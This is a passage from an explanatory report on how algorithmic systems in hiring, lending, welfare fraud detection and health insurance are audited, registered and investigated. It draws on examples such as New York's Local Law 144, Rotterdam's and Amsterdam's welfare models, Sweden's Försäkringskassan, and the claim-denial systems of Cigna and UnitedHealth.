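An impact ratio based on the median score can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose software scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published impact ratio is 0.92. The employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 140 are men and 60 are women. The ratio for interviews is therefore 0.43, which the employer does not have to publish.

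An employer whose audit showed 0.43 could keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected woman's lawyer could cite the audit. The audits also leave out age and disability, so iTutorGroup's rule against older applicants would not have appeared in one. *Null Compliance*, a study in which Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers, calls them disparate impact studies because they measure one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

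### Who decides that a tool is covered

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer decides whether its own tool meets this test. If it tells recruiters to give a score the same weight as other factors, it can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and it does not have to report that conclusion to the city. An employer that expects a bad audit result has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

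The students found audits from 18 of the 391 employers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) then collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had an audit among them. The study cites an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use hiring software, but the gap does not measure lawbreaking, because the law does not cover software that only stores applications or jobs with no connection to the city.

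Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, had more power to investigate because his office audits public bodies. It examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the audit period as July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received two complaints. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test it, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools.

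The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. DiNapoli's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those 17 cases were not proven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. Still, the department's count was a poor guide to what a closer reading of the same evidence would find.

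DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. Complaints could not make up for this because nobody had told these employers' applicants about the tool.

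A fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones gives a large employer little reason to worry. The city might do better to require a short return from every employer above a certain size, including those that think they have no covered tool. It could then check a random sample of the employers that reported none.

### Registers in Britain and the European Union

A register lists the systems in use, so that people do not have to discover each one themselves. In Britain, public bodies describe their tools on a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but that November The Guardian reported that no department had registered an AI system since it became compulsory.

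The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published the register entry for its advances model on 16 December 2025, more than four years after the model came into use. A refused claimant can learn from the entry that software may have been involved, and DWP states there that she can appeal in the ordinary way. DWP withheld 17 fields, including the scale of use, so she cannot tell how often the model plays a part. It relied on section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement, and also withheld the model's name, although the entry is titled "Universal Credit Advances Model".

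New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and the latest list contained a record number. But City & State (2026) noted in August, in its coverage of another report by DiNapoli, that the city depends on agencies to report their own tools. So a rising total could mean that agencies use more tools or that they have become more honest about them.

The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems. Makers of software for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits must register their products. Public authorities must also register that they use them, but private employers and banks need not. A rejected job applicant will be able to look up a hiring product and read what its maker says it does, but the database will not show whether the company that rejected her had bought it. Systems for policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see.

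The Act handles doubtful cases better than New York's law does. A maker that decides its hiring product is not high-risk, perhaps because it performs only a narrow clerical task, must register that decision, so regulators can see who has claimed the exemption. New York has no such record of employers that decide its law does not apply to them. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in 2025, but legislators kept it.

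The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU adopted this summer postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. Makers of AI built into products that already have EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028. Software on the market before its deadline is largely exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, so a company could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without the new duties applying. Makers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

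Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, makers will have to keep technical documentation and logs, and test their data for bias. Public bodies and banks will have to assess a system's likely effect on people's rights before using it, and send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. Equality bodies will be able to demand a system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the authority to organise a test. The equality bodies' powers matter most for unseen harm, since Xenidis found that these bodies now hardly know where to ask. The high-risk list covers life and health insurance but not car insurance, so the rules will not help the driver with the €900 quote.

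### A student lender in Massachusetts

An inspector can demand a company's records instead of relying on what it chooses to publish. Massachusetts did this with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement over Earnest's use of automated underwriting.

Campbell's main allegation concerned the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who fail to repay federal loans within a few years. Earnest had used it in the model that scored refinancing applicants. Two graduates with the same salary, debts and credit history could therefore get different scores because one had attended a college with a higher default rate. Campbell alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants less likely than white applicants to get a loan, and more likely to get worse terms. She also objected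 to a rule that had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and said that some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons.

Few of the people affected could have worked this out. An applicant would have had to know that her college counted and how applicants from other colleges fared. A test using matched applications that differed only in the applicant's name would also have missed it, because both applications would have listed the same college.

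Earnest might have defended the factor by showing that it predicted default even after accounting for each applicant's own finances. The company settled, so no court considered that defense. Campbell also faulted Earnest for not testing its models for disparate impact, and the settlement requires it to test them and report to her office. In Derek Mobley's lawsuit, by contrast, Workday had tested its software, but attorney-client privilege kept the results from the plaintiffs.

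### The American retreat from disparate impact

Campbell's case about the college factor rested on disparate impact, so she did not need to show that Earnest meant to discriminate by race. Federal agencies used to bring disparate impact cases too. In April 2025 President Trump ordered all of them to give the doctrine as little priority as the law allowed, and they have been dismantling it since.

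The regulator of national banks told its examiners that July to stop looking for disparate impact. By the end of September the EEOC had begun closing every pending charge that relied on the doctrine alone, leaving the people who had complained to sue on their own. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money. The consumer finance bureau and the Federal Trade Commission followed in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion on whether the doctrine is constitutional in employment cases. Kim and Eisler read it as a sign that the administration will no longer pursue such claims, but note that a later administration can overrule the opinion.

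How much protection remains depends on the kind of decision.

| Decision | Can the person affected still sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, under federal employment law |
| Housing, including mortgages | Yes. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015 by five votes to four |
| Other credit | In dispute, since the consumer finance bureau's 2026 rule rejects the doctrine |
| Services run with federal money | Not under the federal civil rights law on race. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce the ban |

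The retreat has the largest effect on the programmes in the last row, which include many state benefits. Brookings explained before it began that only federal agencies could bring federal claims over unjustified racial disparities in these programmes, so nobody else can bring them when the agencies stop. Some states have their own laws, so a lender that operates in Massachusetts still has to worry about disparities in its results there.

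The administration's argument that such liability pushes companies to decide by race is persuasive where a company has a large gap and no obvious way to reduce it. But Earnest could deal with the college factor by leaving it out, without needing a quota.

Disclosure is less useful when no one acts on it. Mortgage data still record refusals by race. A federal bank examiner who sees a large racial gap in refusals may now look for evidence that the bank treated applicants differently because of their race, but has no instruction to ask whether a neutral rule caused the gap and whether the bank could replace that rule.

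### An inspection that nobody outside can check

Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the post-Brexit rights of citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway who live there. It opened an inquiry into the benefits department's advances model because of reports that the model might discriminate by nationality. The department showed visiting IMA staff data that it classed as too sensitive to publish. On 6 August 2026 the IMA closed the inquiry with no further action.

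The visit let the inspectors look into whether the model uses nationality as an input, which outsiders cannot determine, and they accepted the department's assurance that it does not. The IMA also concluded that the citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. But according to the department's published figures, the model referred non-UK nationals for checks 2.27 times as often as UK nationals.

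Both could be true. The published figure covers all non-UK nationals, and the rate for EU citizens may be much lower. The IMA may also have decided that being checked more often is no disadvantage if the referrals are equally accurate and the delay is usually a day. The IMA did not say in its notice which of these it relied on, and readers cannot see the evidence.

The notice also cites the model's entry in the public register and the department's fairness assessment. The department wrote both, so they add detail but not an independent view. The IMA also cites reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator, which are more independent. A monitor could publish, without revealing the model's inputs, the referral rate for EU citizens, the number of files it examined and its reasons for accepting the difference.

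### A ministerial answer and a live test

Parliament can question departments directly, but the answer depends on how the question is worded. According to UK Parliament, for example, the minister Lilian Greenwood told the Conservative MP Ben Spencer in October 2026 that the department does not use AI or machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Spencer had also asked what share of the referrals proved correct.

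That phrase could exclude the advances model. The employee's review may not count as a fraud investigation, and a request for an advance is separate from the claim for Universal Credit itself. Any fraud investigation would also come later and at a person's request, so the model's referral would not be direct.

The model the department was testing in November selects claims for a Targeted Case Review, though staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK. In the review, an employee checks whether a claimant's details and payments are correct, and any mistakes found may be innocent. The department can therefore still maintain that no model refers claims directly for fraud investigation.

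Greenwood's answer had listed the expansion of Targeted Case Reviews among the department's measures against fraud, without mentioning a model. Her sentence would have been equally accurate whether or not the test had begun. Calling the process a review rather than an investigation may make little difference to a claimant who has to find bank statements for it.

To get the figures, an MP would have to ask how many claims, payments or requests of any kind a model had selected for any check by an employee, and how many of those checks found nothing wrong.

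### What disclosure costs

Audits put some of the burden on companies, and some companies try to avoid it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that Local Law 144 had led some New York employers to give up automated tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. That protects applicants from a biased program, but the recruiter who replaces it may be just as biased and leaves no scores to audit. Employers could not avoid the law this way if it covered every method of selection, as the mortgage law does.

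Withholding credit scores from the public data protects people's privacy but limits what outside researchers can check. Regulators could reduce this problem by giving approved researchers supervised access to the full file, or by running outsiders' analyses and returning only the results.

When deciding what to publish, governments worry most about fraud. After a committee of MPs criticised the use of machine learning on benefit claims in January 2025, the department's most senior official said that publishing too much could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. This is plausible, because a gang that knew which answers raised the risk score could change them. According to the register entry, the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud in advances. The fraud that might return if criminals learned to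 evade the model is a stronger argument for secrecy than its small direct savings.

But this argument applies only to the inputs, their weights and the score that triggers a check. It is hard to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing how many requests the model assesses, how many innocent people it sends for checks or how many refusals are mistakes. The department evidently accepts part of this, since it published referral rates by age and nationality six months after the MPs' criticism. It could publish the same rates for the claims its new model selects for review, along with the number of reviews that found nothing wrong.

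## Investigative journalism and information requests

The UK benefits department decides which figures about its advances model to publish. Journalists and campaign groups try to get the rest through freedom of information laws, which let anyone ask a public body for its documents. They don't need a complaint to begin, so they can investigate a system even when the people it targets suspect nothing. Reporters typically choose an agency that probably scores people, ask for its documents and code, appeal if it refuses, test whatever they get, and look for people the system picked out.

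The fullest example is an investigation that the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired published in March 2023. It examined the model that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to check for fraud.

### How reporters got Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, language skills, the length of their last relationship and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It gave everyone a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes.

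Lighthouse Reports wanted the code showing how a city built its model, the model file that can score any person, and the training data of past cases. It sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city handed over the model file about a year later, when it faced a possible court case.

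Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with a chart of each variable. The reporters found the real records behind the charts in the page's source code, as Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said the disclosure should not have happened and asked the reporters to delete the data. They kept it until publication, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law.

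### Changing one fact about everybody

The reporters counted a score as high if it was in the top tenth of scores in the training data. They first compared groups, such as men and women, using the original records. Then they made two copies of the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran both through the model. This works like a correspondence test, but the reporters could change any of the 315 facts for nearly 13,000 people without waiting for replies.

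| Change | Effect on the chance of a high score |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 times as likely |
| Language requirement not passed, instead of passed two years ago | More than 1.5 times |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times |
| Mother with money problems, instead of a man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother, instead of a single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

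Age had the largest effect. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with the youngest people scoring highest. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Language is probably the most serious legal issue, because the Dutch equality body regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin.

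The two kinds of comparison sometimes gave different results. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-scoring group as in the data overall. When the reporters gave everyone one child, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things parents tend to share, such as a past relationship. Women scored only 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing only the recorded sex made a difference of almost 0.02. Something else in the records, possibly women's better Dutch, offset about half of the penalty.

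For the last two rows of the table, the reporters built profiles from traits they already knew would raise the score and compared them with profiles that had the opposite traits. The fivefold difference is therefore close to the largest they could expect to find, and it is weak evidence about a typical recipient.

### What the Rotterdam test left open

The city did not release the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters could not calculate hit rates. Young people's higher scores could have been accurate if they broke the rules more often. Even with the outcomes, it would have been hard to tell whether they did, because earlier investigators had sometimes singled out particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

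The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found rule breaches in about 21% of cases, which implies that about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have broken a rule and 68 would not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh given these numbers.

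Lighthouse and Wired worked with a local newspaper, Vers Beton, to find people the model had flagged. One was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly without finding any wrongdoing. According to Wired's account of her case, which the Pulitzer Center reprinted, auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Reporters who covered the Dutch student-grant checks could find cases more easily because lawyers already had files from students who had appealed.

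Rotterdam accepted the findings and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It agreed that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but would not share details of the replacement it was designing. The city had already suspended the old model in 2021, after the auditors' criticism and its own failure to remove the bias, although some later articles suggest that the investigation ended it. The investigation gave the public an explanation in 2023, six years after the city began using the model.

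### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In January 2023 Lighthouse sent a similar request to Amsterdam, which was developing a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city complied immediately. It had worked hard to make the model fair, leaving out sex, nationality and age and using only 15 facts about each applicant. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual outcomes, so it ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and gave them only the totals.

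The first version of the model produced these results, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

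Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants. An official who looked only at the second row might think that the model favoured non-Dutch applicants, because a flag on them was more likely to be right. When the groups differ in how often applications really need investigation, no realistic model can make all four rows equal, so somebody has to choose which to equalise. Amsterdam chose the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

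To correct the bias, the city changed the weights of past cases in the training data. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other cases. In tests on old applications, most of the gap by nationality disappeared, but the gap between parents and others grew.

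The city then used the model on live applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding faulty applications. The city abandoned the pilot that November.

Amsterdam had also measured bias among the caseworkers whom the model was meant to replace, a comparison that few agencies make. They too wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, so going back to them did not remove the bias. In March 2022, a council that included welfare recipients told the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

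The reporters had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. They saw no sign that the city had altered anything, and their results largely matched its internal reports.

### Sweden's supervisor hands over the data

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, was the least open of the agencies that Lighthouse approached. For three years from October 2021, it rejected nearly all of the newsroom's requests. When reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, it replied that they were confidential. A senior official accidentally copied a reporter into an email that read "let's hope we are done with him!"

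In 2018 the agency's independent supervisor, the ISF, concluded that a model used to select for checks parents claiming an allowance for time off work with a sick child did not treat them equally. Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked the ISF for the data behind its report, and the ISF released it, although the agency had refused to release the same dataset.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* uses data on 6,129 investigations from 2017. It compares the 5,082 that the model selected with the 1,047 that the agency chose at random.

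| Group | Compared with | How much more often selected | How much more often selected despite having made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Below-median income | Above-median income | 3.0 times | More than 3 times |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.3 times | More than 3 times |

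The case about women is the strongest, because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. Selecting someone with a foreign background was 1.2 times as likely to uncover a mistake as selecting someone with a Swedish background, but the model still selected people with a foreign background more often than their share of the mistakes in the random sample would justify. The reporters could not tell why the model selected people this way, because they had outcomes but no model, whereas in Rotterdam they had the model but no outcomes.

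After the supervisor's criticism, the agency had written its own fairness test, and the reporters applied it to the data. A group passes if its share of the people selected is between half and double its share of a random sample, and the two shares differ by no more than 30 percentage points. If women made up half of the applicants, they could make up almost 75% of the people selected, nearly three times as many as men, and the model would pass without further checks.

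The agency justified its secrecy by the scale of fraud, so the reporters also examined its estimate that parents deliberately defrauded it of SEK 800 million (€69 million) a year through this allowance. The agency had counted every application with at least two wrong days as fraud, without establishing intent. Raising the limit to four days would have cut the share of faulty applications that it treated as fraud from nearly a quarter to just over 6%.

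The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that a wrongly selected person suffers no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But the agency can delay payments while it investigates, and Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes parents whom this left without money for basics.

The story appeared in November 2024, and the following June the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection. *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY's letter to the agency, cites Lighthouse's article as one reason. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the agency no longer used it (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)). The agency told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish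 welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, that it had stopped to check the model against the EU's AI Act, and that it now had better data from employers. The reporting clearly prompted the inspection and probably hastened the model's end, but parents whom the model had wrongly selected still have no ruling to rely on.

### France publishes its code and keeps scoring

The French family-benefits agency, Cnaf, calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month from data on more than 32 million people. Having a low income, being unemployed or receiving disability benefits can raise a person's score, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. In October 2024, the group and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the system, and ten more have since joined them.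 Cnaf had told Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias, but the groups later obtained a 2025 internal study that they say acknowledged discriminatory effects.

Cnaf had refused to release the code of the model in use, but on 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new version. Five days later it filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of the current code and did not mention the publication, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court.

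The lawsuit also affected discussions inside the agency. According to minutes of its ethics working group (Cnaf, 2025), there is a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe, and a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid. The minutes also note that a court could treat a score as an automated decision if it largely determines the outcome, even when a person is involved. The EU Court of Justice had applied the same reasoning to the credit agency SCHUFA. The campaigners have won disclosure but not the ban they want, and Cnaf still uses risk scores to help choose whom to check.

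### Several ways into the UK benefits department

In 2021 the legal campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that they suspected of targeting disabled people. They planned to sue and spent three years finding out how it worked. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, Foxglove concluded that caseworkers reviewed every case without seeing the risk score, and that it could not prove the algorithm decided anything. Foxglove ended the case.

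That result leaves a gap, because a score that never decides a claim can still determine who is checked, as it does in the advances model. The published figures for that model also fit Foxglove's specific suspicion poorly, since the model was less likely to refer people who reported an illness. Three years of legal work therefore produced less evidence about unequal treatment than one table of referral rates.

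Other campaigners helped to get that table published. The department refused many requests from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, before disclosing in its accounts in July 2022 that it was using machine learning. The charity later obtained an internal fairness analysis from February 2024, which found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Guardian reported on the analysis that December, and the department published its fuller assessment seven months later.

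Morgan Currie and Alli Spring, of the University of Edinburgh, studied requests that other people had already made. For *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025), they collected 51 requests to the department about automated fraud detection from WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes requests and replies. The department had answered 7 in full and 24 in part. By reading the 44 internal documents in the replies together with official reports, they identified at least five models. One was the advances model, and the others, which were pilots at the time of the requests, looked for undeclared partners, earnings, housing problems and savings. Currie and Spring call their method a "good faith mosaic" because officials often refuse requests on the grounds that harmless fragments might reveal something harmful when combined, while the researchers combined fragments for the public's benefit.

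In the collection, people who asked for a named document did better than those who asked how the department used AI. Persistence mattered even more, as four requests produced documents only after the requester complained to the information regulator. Two people who asked for the data protection assessment of the advances model received nothing, while two others who complained got a heavily redacted copy. Someone who doesn't know the complaints procedure may therefore wrongly conclude that a document can't be obtained.

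Asking a supervisor worked in Sweden but failed in Britain. In July 2023 someone asked the National Audit Office (NAO) for the papers it held on the department's models. The NAO refused under an exemption for auditors, explaining in *DWP use of AI to prevent fraud* (2023) that the department had supplied the papers in confidence and that releasing them would make audited bodies less cooperative. The concern is reasonable, but it means an auditor's access does not necessarily help anyone else. Requesters can appeal against a refusal, but Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that nobody has a similar right to challenge what a department leaves out of the public register.

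### Spain's Supreme Court and the BOSCO code

Spain gives some households, including many on low incomes, a discount on their electricity bills. Households apply to an electricity company, which uses a government-supplied program called BOSCO to check whether they qualify. Civio, a foundation that combines journalism with campaigning for open government, made an online tool to help people work out whether they were entitled to the discount. It then learned that BOSCO was rejecting some applicants who were entitled to it.

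Civio asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release technical documents and test results but not the code, accepting that intellectual property protected it. Civio lost in court in 2021 and again on appeal in 2024. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those decisions and recognised Civio's right to see the code. It held that intellectual property and security concerns did not automatically outweigh the public's interest in checking a program that affects people's social rights.

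Source code is especially useful for checking a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed rules. Someone who knows the law can compare it with the code line by line, and a single wrong condition would prove that the program wrongly refuses everyone the condition applies to. In Rotterdam, the code alone would have revealed much less, because the rules were in the model file that the code had produced from past cases. The Spanish ruling therefore helps most with plain errors. A campaigner who suspects unequal treatment would still need the model or its results.

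### Which systems reporters can reach

The law gives reporters much less access to information when a private company is involved. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), the reporter Todd Feathers describes how the privacy organisation EPIC asked public agencies about fraud software from the company Pondera. Some agencies never answered. Others released contracts that required tests of the software but withheld the results as proprietary or confidential. Feathers writes that agencies regularly refuse his own requests for similar reasons.

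A bank, insurer or employer that makes its own decisions usually has no duty to answer journalists' information requests. The Markup could analyse mortgage refusals only because lenders have to report them, and reporters investigating insurers have often relied on what staff told them.

These investigations are also slow and expensive. Lighthouse spent nearly two years obtaining the Rotterdam material and another six months working on the stories with Wired, and it had to pay for requests in some countries, such as Ireland. Editors also have to believe readers will care about the result. A finding like Foxglove's, that a suspected harm could not be proved, rarely makes a front page, so published investigations probably overstate how often suspicious systems turn out to be harmful.

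Published investigations leave out most of the systems that journalists could not get access to. Rotterdam and Amsterdam cooperated more than other cities, and both had already been looking for bias in their own models. Cities that refused may have worse models or more cautious lawyers, so the number of exposed systems cannot be used to estimate how many others treat people unfairly. A successful investigation may also be out of date. The Swedish results, published in 2024, were based on data from 2017, and the agency refused to release newer data.

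## Staff and former staff who speak up

Much of what the public knows about software in American health insurance comes from people who worked with it. Staff can explain what code or a table of refusals leaves out, such as why the company wanted the system, what targets managers set for the people using it, and who had already complained about its mistakes. This evidence is most useful when an employee signs off on every decision, because the company can then claim that the software decides nothing.

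### Cigna's bulk denials

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, the insurer that managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter, so it looked as if someone had considered his case.

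In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna produced such letters. The company listed the conditions for which it would pay for each test or treatment. Software marked claims that did not match the list, and medical directors rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to reject 50 claims.

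The reporters also saw an internal spreadsheet that recorded how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors made about 264,000 of the denials. One of them, who had signed van Terheyden's letter, made 121,000.

According to former executives and internal documents, Cigna rejected small claims in bulk to save money. An ordinary medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay such claims than to question them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. A presentation estimated that the company would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. It also predicted a "negative customer experience", but Cigna added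 the test. Another document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews happen after treatment, nobody loses care. It also said it was incorrect that doctors reject claims without examining them, but would not elaborate. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that the company had a right to deny.

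Muney's argument is partly sound, because a computer can compare a test with a diagnosis. But the comparison can fail when the test is what establishes the diagnosis. Cigna rejected van Terheyden's first appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, and it paid only after an independent reviewer overruled it, seven months after the test. The documents do not show how many of the other denials were wrong. To find out, someone would have to decide a random sample of them again, as Michigan could have done with its fraud cases.

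### Keeping to the forecast at UnitedHealth

The best-known evidence about UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, comes from four stories that Casey Ross and Bob Herman wrote for the health news outlet STAT in 2023. The stories are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Their investigation began with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*.

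More than 31 million older and disabled Americans use private Medicare Advantage plans instead of the public Medicare insurance. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages rehabilitation after a hospital stay for many of these plans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients, using facts such as diagnosis, age and living situation, and forecasts when the patient will be ready to leave a nursing home.

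Patients and nursing homes could see part of the pattern. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, several noted that insurers often stopped paying on the date the tool had predicted. This could have meant that the forecasts were accurate, or that NaviHealth made them come true.

Internal documents pointed to the second explanation. In 2022 NaviHealth told its case managers, who follow patients' progress and recommend whether to extend a stay, to keep stays within 3% of the forecast. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. The company calculated the margin across all of a case manager's patients. One case manager was listed with 27 patients. If the software had forecast 17 days for each, or 459 days in total, the margin would be less than five days. A single patient who needed another week would use it up, unless someone else left early. The 2023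 target did count patients who left early, so the limit may have tightened less than it appears.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only former case manager to speak under her own name in the story about the targets. NaviHealth had fired her that spring. She said it was for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target.

Staff had warned their managers as early as 2021. In internal messages that STAT obtained, case managers complained that NaviHealth's doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip, which public Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told the reporters that the company had not known of these complaints.

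Another former case manager said that when patients won an appeal, her supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately so that NaviHealth could restart the review and issue another denial. A patient might therefore gain only three or four days from an appeal that would count as a success in the statistics.

UnitedHealth said NaviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria, and the 1% target was one of several performance measures that did not apply to any individual patient's care.

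Much of this can be true without refuting what the former employees said. The medical director makes the final decision, but the case manager decides whether to ask for more days. If she expects trouble for missing the target, she may not ask, and the medical director will have less reason to extend the stay. Some of the staff thought the tool itself was useful but objected to managers treating its forecast as a deadline.

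Regulators proposed rules on insurers' internal criteria in December 2022, three months before the first story, so Goldsmith Awards gives the series too much credit when it says the reporting prompted new federal rules. The rules that took effect in 2024 require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, and the regulator said that a forecast alone could not justify ending payment. The reporting is more likely to have led NaviHealth to drop secret restrictions on requests for rehabilitation in November 2023. The restrictions had sent requests from most permanent nursing-home residents straight to the company's doctors, who usually refused them, according to staff. NaviHealth said the change followed a standard review.

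### What the lawsuits have forced open

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), the insurer paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

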